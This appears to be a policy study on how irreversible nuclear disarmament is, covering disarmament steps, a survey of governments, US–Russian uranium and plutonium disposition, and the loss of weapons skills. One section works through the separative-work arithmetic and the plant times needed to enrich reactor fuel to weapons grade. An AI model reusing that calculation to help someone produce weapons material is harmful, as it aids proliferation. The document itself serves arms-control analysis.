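| Step | Effect on irreversibility | Estimated time to reverse, or delay added | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
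| Remove warheads and disable delivery vehicles | Limited | No figure; fairly easy | Converting vehicles is slow and costly and would damage conventional forces |
| Monitor stored warheads and pits | Limited | No figure; technically easy while assembly plants remain | Storage sites are highly secret |
| Destroy pits | Moderate | Years, or months to a year with a working pit plant | Inspectors must not see weapon designs |
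| Stop producing pits | Moderate | Months or years for 10 to 100 pits, then perhaps as long again for the weapons | Secret production is hard to detect |
| Destroy or disable pit plants | Significant | Several years | Monitoring must continue; small workshops are easy to hide |
| Dispose of weapons-usable material | Significant | At least two to five years | Plutonium is slow, expensive and disputed; HEU is much easier |
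| Close military enrichment and reprocessing plants and plutonium reactors | Significant | About five years, less with a large civilian industry | Parties must agree what "elimination" means; converted plants need inspection |
| Stop funding weapons design laboratories | Significant | No figure | Civilian research continues and is hard to monitor |
| Destroy all enrichment and reprocessing plants, civilian ones included | Significant | Five to ten years, perhaps longer, for a few dozen weapons | Countries that depend on nuclear power would resist |

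Five of the nine steps are rated significant, so the time estimates are more informative than the ratings. The estimates also need to be read together, because closing military plants causes a delay of about five years only if the state has already disposed of its material. Mayhew and colleagues similarly write that ending pit production is effective only if the state also eliminates its existing pits. They expect the steps to achieve much more together than separately.

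Some of the easier steps are also useful. Blending down HEU is comparatively cheap, and disposing of weapons material is rated significant. Disabling delivery vehicles would mean partly dismantling aircraft and missiles and letting inspectors look inside, but the effect would be limited. The study therefore recommends concentrating on the weapons and leaving most delivery vehicles alone. The simplest step, taking warheads off missiles, may give slightly more warning than its rating suggests. Cliff and colleagues estimate that remounting warheads would take hours or days, but Mayhew and colleagues think that doing so on a large scale would take longer and that satellites could detect it.

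Destroying pits could let non-nuclear-weapon states take a larger part in checking all later steps, a benefit that the rating does not capture. A pit's shape and weight are usually secret, and destroying the pits removes much of the classified information that keeps foreign inspectors out.

The effect of closing weapons laboratories is harder to assess. Losing weapons expertise would slow a state's return to nuclear weapons, but any country with a civilian nuclear sector will still employ physicists and engineers, and outsiders cannot reliably tell from budgets what they are working on. Closing the known laboratories could also, arguably, make a secret programme more tempting, because a government that can openly resume work has less reason to hide it. Mayhew and colleagues acknowledge this risk but still rate the step as significant, partly because it would signal that the state was serious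 about disarmament.

All these estimates are expert judgements, and the longer ones may be too long. The study notes that the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, produced the first weapons in about four years with almost no existing industry or knowledge. A state today would start with far more knowledge. On the other hand, the wartime programme had produced only a handful of weapons by the end of the war, and few governments could spend on that scale without attracting attention. The study sets its threshold at ten weapons because today's arsenals run from dozens to thousands, and it accepts that a state could build a few sooner.

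### What governments told the Vienna Center

Mayhew and colleagues held 16 off-the-record interviews with officials from all the UN's regional groups and sent selected governments an anonymous survey. Together, the interviews and survey included three of the five nuclear-weapon states and 14 non-nuclear-weapon states. The survey had 29 questions, according to VCDNP, and covered disarmament steps, assurances against rearmament, obstacles, costs, and who should do the verification.

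For each of the nine steps, respondents chose between a political commitment, a treaty without verification and a treaty with verification. Both groups mostly wanted a verified treaty. No non-nuclear-weapon state would accept anything less for the closure of weapons-related enrichment and reprocessing plants. Some of these states would accept less for several other steps, including the deepest, the destruction of all enrichment and reprocessing plants. Perhaps they thought the demolition of a plant would be evident without formal verification. According to the survey's summary, respondents were largely receptive to carrying out early steps through unilateral or political measures. That overstates the support shown in the answers to this question, where a verified treaty was still the usual choice.

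The two groups disagreed more about who should be in charge of verification. Most non-nuclear-weapon states wanted the IAEA or a new international body to verify the steps, although many accepted that the disarming states could check one another at the beginning. The nuclear-weapon states much preferred checking one another, in some cases at every step, but two of the three saw a role for the IAEA in verifying the disposition of material and the closure of production plants. One interviewee from a nuclear-weapon state argued for including non-nuclear-weapon states by asking, "if they are not involved, how will they believe us?" Every respondent except one, which was unsure, agreed that non-nuclear-weapon states should take part in verification without seeing weapon designs.

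Two thirds of the non-nuclear-weapon states said the disarming countries alone should pay for verification, and the rest were unsure. All three nuclear-weapon states thought other states had an interest in contributing. Every non-nuclear-weapon state said that carrying out the commitments of 2000 and 2010 would increase its confidence that disarmament was irreversible, but two of the three nuclear-weapon states disagreed. All three nuclear-weapon states wanted disarmament to proceed step by step while preserving strategic stability, meaning a balance in which no side gains by striking first. Nearly half of the non-nuclear-weapon states agreed, and over a third did not. Many doubted the concept of strategic stability itself and saw it as a way of preventing disarmament.

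Anonymity probably made officials franker than they would be at a review conference, and their answers are good evidence that certain disagreements exist inside governments as well as in their speeches. The answers don't show how common any view is, because only fourteen of more than 180 non-nuclear-weapon states took part and the Vienna Center chose whom to ask. Only three nuclear-weapon states took part, so one official's answer makes the difference between a majority and a minority. Readers also cannot tell which three they were. If they were Britain, France and China, the study has no answers from the United States or Russia, which hold most of the world's warheads. It is also unclear whether officials could deliver the same positions in a negotiation, and the study found that their choices between options were often intuitive or improvised.

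### The right to nuclear energy

The deepest steps conflict with the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT. The article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and governments have argued for years about whether it covers them. Cliff and colleagues treat it as giving states the right to do both under national control. Even on a narrower reading, it plainly covers the power stations that would have to close at Level 5.

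Whether Level 4 violates the right depends on how many countries adopt it. A country that closes its enrichment plants can buy fuel from another, as many countries with power reactors already do. But it then depends on its suppliers, and Cliff and colleagues thought states were highly unlikely to accept that without better international guarantees of supply. At the time, plans to put fuel production under multilateral control were not far advanced.

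If every country closed its enrichment plants, nobody could buy the enriched uranium that most power reactors need, so Mayhew and colleagues conclude that the step would in effect end nuclear power. Some reactors, such as the Canadian CANDU design, run on natural uranium, but Mayhew and colleagues consider them no more acceptable because they also produce plutonium. Countries that had just paid to eliminate their weapons would have to pay again to replace the electricity from their reactors. Developing countries that want nuclear power would object too, although they have no weapons to give up. Mayhew and colleagues expect governments to reject the step in any negotiation unless cheaper sources of power drive nuclear energy out of the market first.

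A compromise would be to ask only the countries that had nuclear weapons to close their plants, which looks fair because they created the problem. But once they had destroyed their stocks and closed all their plants, the countries closest to being able to build a bomb would be non-nuclear-weapon states with civilian enrichment plants, such as Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil. Those countries would lack experience of designing warheads, and their plants would still be under safeguards. But they could start making weapons uranium at once, while a former nuclear-weapon state would first have to build a plant. Cliff and colleagues expect a warhead assembly facility to be easier to build and hide than a plant that makes fissile material. If they are right, the countries that had kept their centrifuges would have the advantage. The United States, Russia and China seem unlikely to agree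 to that, especially if they also had to buy their reactor fuel from the same countries.

This is probably one reason why respondents who favoured limits on fuel production largely wanted them to apply to all states. The non-nuclear-weapon states were evenly split on whether to have limits. Two of the three nuclear-weapon states wanted them, and the third strongly disagreed. The supporters mostly proposed a ceiling on enrichment and a ban on reprocessing, which would let power stations keep running. But a ceiling leaves the centrifuges in place, so a government could exceed it without building anything. It would mainly give other governments a clear limit to monitor.

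## Can weapons uranium and plutonium be put permanently beyond military use?

Once a state has destroyed its pits and its stocks of fissile material, making new HEU or plutonium is usually the slowest part of rearming. Most practical work on irreversibility has therefore dealt with fissile material, and the United States and Russia have done nearly all of it. When the Cold War ended, both held far more HEU and plutonium than their shrinking arsenals could use, and the Soviet collapse raised fears that some of it would be stolen. They have since put hundreds of tonnes of weapons uranium beyond military use but have made far less progress with plutonium.

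### The working group of 1994–95

In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin set up a joint working group on safeguards, transparency and irreversibility. The group's narrow definition of irreversibility required only that surplus material not go into new weapons, whatever its physical form. An intact pit in storage would meet this definition as long as the other side could confirm that it stayed there. Mayhew and colleagues list both monitored storage of pits and conversion of HEU to reactor fuel among the methods the two governments accepted.

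Hafemeister's 2003 chapter, *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*, recounts how quickly the agenda grew. In May 1994 the group agreed to study declarations of all weapons-usable material, mutual inspection of the stores that held material from dismantled warheads, and irreversible transfers to civilian use. In September the presidents added an exchange of figures on total warhead stockpiles. The American side also hoped to confirm that surplus warheads awaiting dismantlement existed, visit production sites and compare production records, but it left out material in weapons and naval fuel.

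In the *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (May 1995), the US and Russian presidents promised that neither country would make weapons from newly produced material, civilian material, or surplus material taken out of eliminated warheads. However, each government decided for itself what was surplus. Russia also kept producing about a tonne of plutonium a year in three old military reactors because they supplied heat and power to nearby towns. It had agreed in 1994 to keep this plutonium out of weapons and to close the reactors by the end of 2000, but the last one ran until 2010.

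Russia broke off the talks in late 1995. The presidents had agreed that neither side would hand over data until the two countries had an agreement to protect it, and they never concluded one. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, reported that the impasse had halted cooperation on several other security issues.

Hafemeister cites three reasons from Matthew Bunn for why the talks failed. The Russian government had inherited a tradition of secrecy, many American officials were just as unwilling to open their sites, and Washington never offered Moscow much in return. Mayhew and colleagues add that Russia guarded its warhead stores even more closely than its pit stores, and think the talks collapsed over counting warheads. If they are right, the presidents may have lost a modest agreement on material by tying it to a much more sensitive one on warheads. Some American experts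 thought at the time that the agenda was too ambitious. Work on surplus material continued under other agreements.

### "Practically irrecoverable"

The working group ended before it had to decide when material was permanently beyond recovery. The IAEA has had to decide this for decades, because factories lose small amounts of uranium and plutonium in their waste and its inspectors need a rule for when to stop tracking them. Under the agency's rules, safeguards can end once material has become "practically irrecoverable". The phrase dates from the safeguards system that preceded the NPT, and the drafters of the NPT system kept it.

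The test is partly economic. In 1989 the agency asked consultants for exact criteria covering "measured discards", waste whose nuclear content the operator has measured before throwing it away. The consultants could not write one rule for every kind of waste or settle what "uneconomic to recover" meant in practice. Two of the agency's staff, Abdul Fattah and Nikolai Khlebnikov, proposed criteria in 1991 but conceded that universal ones would be unrealistic.

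A limit on concentration alone would be a poor test for ending safeguards on waste that contains plutonium. Suppose the IAEA ended safeguards on any waste with less than 0.1 grams of plutonium per kilogram. A site with 10,000 tonnes of waste at half that concentration would be exempt from inspection, although it would hold 500 kg of plutonium. That is enough for about sixty weapons, at the IAEA's figure of roughly 8 kg each. Inspectors would still have to track a single drum slightly above the limit. A limit on the total amount would not solve the problem either, because plutonium is much easier to extract from a liquid than from glass.

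Whether waste is worth processing also depends on who is paying. A power company compares the cost of recovery with the price of fresh fuel. A government that wants a bomb compares it with the cost of a new plutonium reactor and the risk that others will notice the construction, so it may process waste that no company would.

Mayhew and colleagues conclude that any judgement about irreversible disposition will need some flexibility. The IAEA already considers each country's circumstances, including its nuclear industry, when it plans inspections. The same reasoning could apply to waste, which is easier to exploit in a country with a working reprocessing plant. But the nuclear-weapon states might insist on identical rules for everyone, and rivals would find it hard to accept a judgement that one of them could be trusted with material that the other could not.

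Inspectors can stop monitoring material once it passes the test, which would make disarmament cheaper to verify. But if they pass material that could still be used in weapons, nobody will be watching when a government starts to recover it.

### Blending down uranium

Operators blend down HEU by mixing it with uranium that contains little uranium-235, until the mixture is weak enough for reactor fuel. The two main isotopes of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so no ordinary chemical process can separate them, and recovering the weapons uranium requires an enrichment plant. As early as 1966, the United States offered to transfer 60 tonnes of HEU to peaceful use under safeguards if the Soviet Union transferred 40 tonnes. Both countries would take the HEU from weapons that they would demonstrably destroy.

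How much has a state lost when it blends its uranium down? Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). An enrichment plant takes in feed and divides it into a product, which has more uranium-235, and tails, which have less. The separative work is

SWU = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

where P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed. V is a function of the share of uranium-235, written x, in each of them: V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). The unit is a kilogram of separative work, and a plant's capacity is the number of units it can perform in a year.

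Making 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium from 4.4% reactor fuel, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the tails, requires (90 − 0.3) ÷ (4.4 − 0.3) = 21.9 kg of feed and leaves 20.9 kg of tails. The value function V is 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 2.81 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass, then subtracting the feed from the other two, gives 1.76 + 120.49 − 61.43, or about 61 separative work units. Starting from natural uranium (0.711%) takes about 193.

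| Feed | Amount needed for 1 kg of 90% uranium | Separative work |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 218 kg | 193 units |
| Reactor fuel (4.4%) | 22 kg | 61 units |

About two thirds of the work of making weapons uranium is already done in reactor fuel. A small plant with a capacity of 10,000 units a year would need nearly six months to make 25 kg of weapons uranium from natural uranium, but only about eight weeks from 4.4% fuel. A plant that could supply one large power reactor has roughly twelve times that capacity and could make the same amount from reactor fuel in less than a week. These times are minimums because they leave out rearranging the centrifuges and converting the product into metal.

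Blending is partly reversible until a reactor burns the uranium. Most of the uranium-235 then splits, and the rest stays in spent fuel that is too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding.

### The uranium that Russia sold

The 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium that Russia sold under the 1993 HEU Purchase Agreement would have been enough for about 20,000 warheads at 25 kg each. Russia lost control of the uranium on delivery, before American reactors burned it, and could have recovered it only by persuading its main rival, the United States, to return it.

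The original price was about $12 billion, roughly $8 billion for the separative work in the fuel and $4 billion for the natural uranium, so the United States was mostly paying for enrichment that Soviet plants had done decades earlier. According to Hafemeister, by the end of 2002 Russia had turned 171 tonnes of HEU into 5,027 tonnes of LEU and received about $2.5 billion.

American monitors could visit the three Russian plants up to 24 times a year and had a permanent office. They checked seals and documents, watched important steps and measured the uranium's enrichment. Russia accepted closer monitoring after the United States paid it $100 million in advance, but when Hafemeister wrote, only one plant had adequate equipment to confirm that the feed was weapons-grade. The monitors also relied on spot checks and did not follow the uranium from the warhead to the blending plant. They could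 therefore be fairly sure that weapons-grade uranium was being eliminated, but less sure that particular warheads had been dismantled. This uncertainty hardly affects how irreversible the sale was, because uranium from a storeroom could have been used in a new warhead just as easily.

Commercial trouble threatened the arrangement more than cheating did. In 1998 the US government privatised the company that bought the fuel, which then had to consider its profits as well as arms control. The market price of uranium fell by more than half between 1996 and 2000, and the arrangement came close to collapse several times. It survived to its completion in 2013, probably because it gave Russia money when the country badly needed it and supplied American power companies with fuel.

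The United States declared 174 tonnes of its highly enriched uranium to be surplus, and planned to blend some of it down and dispose of the rest as waste.

### Why plutonium is harder

Uranium can be diluted with uranium-238, which is abundant and cannot sustain a chain reaction in a weapon, but plutonium has no equivalent isotope in useful quantities. Almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes from a reactor can be made into a bomb, though some mixtures are harder to work with. Operators can mix plutonium with uranium or another element, but a chemist can then separate the two without an enrichment plant.

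The two programmes also differed economically. Blended uranium is ordinary reactor fuel and sells at the market price. Plutonium can also be made into fuel, but it is toxic, needs heavily guarded factories and costs more to turn into fuel than fresh uranium does. Hafemeister attributes the slow progress on plutonium mainly to this economic difference.

In 1992 the White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences what to do with surplus weapons plutonium. In a 1994 report, its committee proposed what became known as the spent fuel standard, under which surplus plutonium should end up "roughly as inaccessible for weapons use" as the plutonium in spent fuel from civilian power stations. A reactor turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, which makes up about 1% of typical spent fuel, so the world already had a larger, growing stock of plutonium in spent fuel. The committee saw little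 point in making weapons plutonium much harder to recover than that, but it also recommended dealing with the risk from the spent fuel itself.

The committee accepted two methods, and the US government later preferred another.

| Method | What operators do | What makes recovery hard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel | Mix plutonium oxide with uranium oxide and burn it in a reactor | Strong radiation; the reactor consumes some plutonium and changes the isotopes in the rest | Expensive; a reprocessing plant can still extract the remainder |
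| Immobilisation | Seal diluted plutonium in a solid with highly radioactive waste, then bury it | Strong radiation and deep burial | The isotopes remain weapons-grade, and the radiation fades |
| Dilute and dispose | Mix plutonium with a secret "inhibitor" material, then bury it | The inhibitor and deep burial | The isotopes remain weapons-grade, and there is no strong radiation |

The radiation that protects spent fuel comes largely from isotopes with half-lives of about thirty years, so after a century only about a tenth of it remains. The spent fuel standard therefore provides less protection over time unless the material is also buried.

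The standard also protects better against theft, a pressing concern in 1994, than against recovery of the plutonium by a government. Thieves would struggle with several hundred kilograms of intensely radioactive fuel, but a government with a reprocessing plant built to handle such fuel would have a much easier task. Russia operates one, so meeting the standard would make recovery slower and harder for it without permanently preventing it. The committee allowed for this by accepting MOX only if nobody reprocessed the fuel afterwards, but that condition depends on a promise.

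### The agreement on 34 tonnes each

Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1998 that each country would dispose of 50 tonnes of plutonium. By the time the two governments signed the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement in 2000, the figure had fallen to 34 tonnes each, to be burned as MOX fuel or immobilised. They left monitoring for later, with a vague provision for an arrangement with the IAEA. Early estimates put the cost at about $4 billion for the United States, without immobilisation, and $1.75 billion for Russia.

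In 2002 the Bush administration dropped immobilisation and kept MOX. Two more protocols to the agreement followed, in 2006 and 2010. Then the costs of the American MOX programme rose, and the Obama administration decided to dilute and bury the plutonium instead. Russian officials objected that the plutonium would still be weapons-grade and that the United States could dig it up. The objection has some merit, because MOX fuel would have changed the isotopes and dilution does not. But the immobilisation that Russia accepted in 2000 would also have left the isotopes unchanged, although it would have surrounded the plutonium with radioactive waste, which dilution does not do.

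Russia's procedural complaint was stronger. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025), a research website, argues that the agreement clearly required Russia's explicit approval for any change of method and that the United States went ahead without it. On this view, Moscow cared little about the plutonium but had good reason to worry about a partner that disregarded a binding obligation.

Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing unfriendly American actions, and left it nine years later. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' translation of the *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), the lower house passed the law on 8 October 2025, the upper house approved it on 22 October, and President Vladimir Putin signed it on 27 October. In TRT World's *Russia dumps plutonium disposition agreement with US*, Sergei Ryabkov, a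 deputy foreign minister, blamed a "fundamental change in circumstances", including American sanctions and NATO's expansion, and said that none of Russia's conditions for resuming the agreement could currently be met. A concession on the disposal method alone would probably not have brought Russia back.

It is uncertain whether Russia was ever legally bound by the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement. TRT World reports that the agreement, as amended in 2010, entered into force in 2011. But IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) concludes that it never did, because Moscow never officially published its 2011 ratification law, which would have taken effect only after publication. If so, the charge that the United States broke a binding obligation is weaker, though a government that has signed an agreement is still expected not to defeat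 its purpose while ratification is pending.

Putin's 2016 decree also forbade any military use of the plutonium that the agreement covered. The 2025 law did not revoke that ban, so both the panel and the website think it still applies. But the ban does little to make the commitment irreversible. The Russian president could easily lift it with another decree, and no foreign inspectors would be there to see what happened to the plutonium. According to the website, the plutonium stays out of weapons mainly because Russia and the United States both have more weapons-grade plutonium than they know how to use. That would no longer be true if their stocks became small. In a world with almost no warheads, the 34 tonnes would matter much more, since by the IAEA's reckoning it is enough for more than 4,000 weapons.

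### The American change of plan

The United States changed its method again in May 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the Energy Department to halt much of the dilute-and-dispose programme and offer surplus plutonium to industry as fuel for advanced reactors. The department had accumulated more than 50 tonnes of surplus weapons-grade plutonium, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer*. In October 2025 the department invited companies to apply for nearly 20 tonnes. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE selects five companies to negotiate receipt of surplus U.S. plutonium* lists this as 4.4 tonnes of metal and 15.3 tonnes of oxide.

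In May 2026, Gardner reported for Reuters, the department chose five companies for advanced negotiations. One of them, Oklo, has since agreed to explore plutonium recycling with another, Standard Nuclear, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Oklo signs MOU with Standard Nuclear to explore plutonium recycling* (2026). The society also reports criticism of the programme as a "free ride" for the department, which would get rid of its surplus plutonium through private firms.

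Burning the plutonium could in principle make it harder to recover than diluting and burying it, since a reactor would consume some of it and make the rest intensely radioactive. That depends on companies building the reactors and fuel factories and on nobody reprocessing the used fuel, but the department's description of the programme includes recycling. If companies separate plutonium from used fuel to use it again, they will repeatedly return it to the form that disposition was meant to eliminate. Until the reactors are running, the plutonium is still weapons-grade and is either in government storage or in transit to a company. Russia has no say in the plan and no right to inspect it.

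### The Trilateral Initiative

Disposition takes decades, so governments also need a way to monitor the material in the meantime. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one from 1996 to 2002, under the Trilateral Initiative. It was meant to let the agency confirm that material from weapons, including intact pits, stayed out of the two countries' weapons programmes.

Ordinary safeguards could not do this. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, treats that problem as the reason for the Initiative. Inspectors would normally measure a pit's mass and isotopes, but the mass is secret, and Russia also treats the exact mixture of plutonium isotopes as secret. The planners therefore wanted an instrument that would check whether a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass, with an information barrier so that inspectors saw only whether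 it passed. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the planners developed a technical approach for plutonium that both countries' defence establishments accepted.

Russia and the United States discussed another solution for a large store at Mayak, in the Urals, largely funded by the United States. Russia would have recast its pits as plain two-kilogram spheres, so that their shape revealed no secrets, and blended plutonium from different stocks before anyone measured the isotopes. Recasting would also have destroyed the pits, so Russia would have had to make new ones to rearm. Under a draft arrangement, American monitors could have visited six times a year and scanned one container from each of up to 120 randomly chosen storage shafts. Russia would have promised to negotiate assurances that material would stay out of weapons before removing it, except in an emergency.

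The Initiative ended in 2002 without going into routine use. Mayhew and Sokov put this down to a lack of interest from new administrations in Washington and Moscow. The partners had worked out how to measure plutonium and place it under IAEA monitoring, but not how to make the arrangement irreversible. Mayhew and Sokov regard the remaining questions about both the Initiative and the plutonium agreement as technical ones that sustained political support might have solved. That is plausible for the choice of disposal method. It is less convincing for stored material, where the main question is whether the owner may ever take it back, which no measuring instrument can settle. The New Agenda Coalition raises the same question about voluntary safeguards.

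### Material that lasts and material that decays

Weapons plutonium and uranium decay too slowly for storage alone to put them beyond military use. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a pit stored today will still have more than 99% of its plutonium-239 in a century. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. Pits age in other ways, and their owner may eventually have to purify and recast the plutonium, but the material remains available to any future government that wants it.

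Tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion in most modern warheads, has a half-life of about 12 years, so a stockpile loses roughly 5.5% of its tritium each year. A state with boosted warheads therefore has to keep replacing the gas, usually with tritium made in a reactor. If it stopped, its warheads would become unreliable within years, even if no one dismantled them.

Halting tritium production is an unusual disarmament measure because the existing supply keeps shrinking through radioactive decay, so a stockpile would only delay the effect. But a halt would not disarm a state on its own. The first nuclear weapons used no tritium, and a state with enough plutonium or HEU could return to simpler designs, which need more fissile material for the same explosion. The state could also restart tritium production, which IAEA safeguards do not cover because tritium is not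 a fissile material.

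## Can a country lose the ability to build nuclear weapons?

To rearm, a state that has destroyed its pits and disposed of its uranium and plutonium needs new material and people who can turn it into a working weapon. Specialists disagree about how long a country keeps that ability after weapons work stops.

### Two views of what a country knows

The conventional view is that nobody can disinvent the bomb. The physics is in textbooks, and governments that have built weapons keep drawings, test data and decades of reports. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) quotes a group of American scholars who compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire and wrote that "it cannot be undone". If they are right, a disarmed state that wanted to rearm would need only material, factories and money.

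Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, and his colleague Graham Spinardi had challenged this view a year earlier in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They distinguished explicit from tacit knowledge. People can write explicit knowledge down in words, equations or diagrams, so they can store and copy it. They learn tacit knowledge by practice and cannot fully put it into words. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would teach someone else to do it.

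People pass on tacit knowledge by working together, so it can be lost if they retire without training successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that this might happen to weapons skills if design and production stopped for about two generations. The documents would survive, but a government that wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them as well as consulting the documents. They called this loss "uninvention" and did not claim it would be permanent.

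### The evidence for tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi began with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By 1943 physicists understood the principle of an atomic bomb, and some thought little work would remain once the fissile material arrived. The first plans for the laboratory provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, largely because practical problems in metallurgy, explosives and electronics were much harder than the physicists had expected.

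They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers relied on computer programs, called codes, of up to a million lines. One interviewee said the codes accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only 50%. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured explosive power. Designers said a newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another gave up writing a classified textbook of the craft because it was "too dynamic".

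The third body of evidence was the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. If explicit knowledge were enough to build them, later programmes should have been much quicker than the first.

| Country | Work began | First test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description of the American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
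| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known in weapons design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training, and shredded but legible papers on implosion |

The Soviet Union and Britain tried to copy the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. In 1944 the British planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 they had more than 5,000, including over 1,000 working on weapons, and had changed the design so much that it was no longer a copy. According to American officials, Pakistan later received a tested design from China but still took several years to master it.

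Iraq's programme before the 1991 Gulf War was the closest there has been to a test of whether a state can make up for missing skills by buying equipment. Iraq bought specialised furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, and it had a large technical workforce. Inspectors found that it had produced at least five designs but had not settled on a practical one, and they blamed a lack of skilled personnel. However, skill was only one of Iraq's difficulties, because Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had forced the country onto a harder route to weapons material.

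### How strong is this evidence?

MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted several weaknesses in their case. Many of the designers they interviewed were resisting a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them an interest in exaggerating the role of judgement, but the few who favoured a ban also thought judgement mattered. Most interviewees had also worked on compact, highly optimised warheads, which tolerate much less error than a simple bomb.

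A more serious problem is that nearly all these countries had to produce their uranium or plutonium while they designed the weapon, so the dates in the table do not show how long the design work took. The Soviet Union started its first plutonium production reactor in June 1948, fourteen months before its first test. Its four years may therefore reflect the time it took to build reactors more than the time it took to acquire tacit knowledge. The first tests by the countries that followed the United States also all seem to have worked, which is surprising if they lacked a vital skill.

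Others point to the Nth Country Experiment, which the American laboratory at Livermore ran in the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* explains that Livermore gave young physicists with no weapons experience access only to unclassified information and asked them for a credible design, which they produced. The experiment is good evidence that a state can recover the design of a basic weapon from open sources, but nobody asked the physicists to build it, and most of the tacit knowledge MacKenzie and Spinardi described concerned making things.

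Mackenzie and Spinardi also accepted that some of the skills would survive outside a weapons programme. Nuclear power stations train people to handle uranium and plutonium, and the mining and arms industries employ explosives specialists. Later scientists also know that the weapons work, so they need not pursue several routes at once as the Americans did. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, Mackenzie and Spinardi conceded that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

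On this evidence, a country could probably lose the ability to make modern warheads, but it is much less likely to lose the ability to make a simple fission bomb if it has the material and an industrial workforce. Losing only the ability to make modern warheads would still matter for disarmament. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a paper by Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, who argued against "virtual deterrence", the idea that disarmed states could deter each other by being ready to rebuild, because weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence".

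### A system that needs constant upkeep

Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, extended the argument from skills to the whole weapons complex. His *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the complex as a large socio-technical system, in which machines, people, organisations and ideas depend on one another. He divides it into materials, competencies, institutions and meanings, such as the belief that the weapons keep a country safe or make it important. The system begins to break down if people stop funding it, training recruits, repairing buildings and persuading politicians to support it.

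Ritchie borrows a distinction from Zahar Koretsky, who studies how technologies decline. In weak decline, people stop making something but the parts of the system survive, so they can reconnect them. In strong decline the parts themselves disappear, because factories are gone and the people who knew the work have died or forgotten it. Ritchie wants disarmament to reach strong decline, and he proposes four ways to get there:

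- break the links between the system's materials, competencies, institutions and meanings;
- end core practices, such as weapons testing and design, so that tacit knowledge fades;
- change how a society thinks about the weapons, if possible until they carry a stigma like that of slavery;
- set up new institutions to manage the ending.

Ritchie's model for the new institutions is the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, under which the United States helped the former Soviet states to secure and dismantle weapons. In a related effort, the United States paid for science centres in Moscow and Kyiv that gave weapons scientists civilian work. Ritchie also expects resistance. Drawing on the political scientist William Walker, he notes that nuclear weapons become embedded in military doctrine, national identity, international prestige, jobs and budgets.

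No established nuclear-armed state has disarmed, so Ritchie applied the framework to the United States in the 1990s. After the Soviet collapse, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, careers in the field became less attractive, and experts left the laboratories. Safety violations closed the uranium workshops at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1994 until the late 1990s. Critics in Congress called this decline "erosion by design". The government then spent heavily on the laboratories to stop it.

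The American ability to test nuclear weapons declined further. The country last tested in 1992, and from 1993 the government required the Energy Department to be able to test again within 24 to 36 months. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired specialists. A 2021 study from Johns Hopkins University concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. John Hopkins, a retired Los Alamos official, wrote that testing "would in essence have to be reinvented, not simply resumed", though he may have wanted more money for the laboratories. In 2017 the Energy Department estimated that it could carry out a simple test in six to ten months "with waivers and simplified processes", but that a test to develop a new capability would take about five years.

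Ritchie concludes that irreversible disarmament is "possible, perhaps even likely, once the process begins". His American evidence supports "possible" better than "likely". The US weapons complex decayed when the government neglected it, but the government noticed and repaired much of the damage because it still wanted the weapons. In a disarmed state, such decay would be a barrier to rearmament only if leaders remained uninterested for long enough. If a new government changed course after five years, most of the experts would still be alive.

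### Thirty-seven years without Rocky Flats

The longest interruption in American weapons work has been in making pits. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made them for decades, more than a thousand a year at its peak. Federal agents raided the plant in June 1989 over suspected environmental crimes, and production there stopped later that year and never resumed. According to Ritchie, the closure left the United States little choice but to stop making the W88 warhead for its submarine missiles, and one estimate was that moving the work elsewhere would take at least 12 years.

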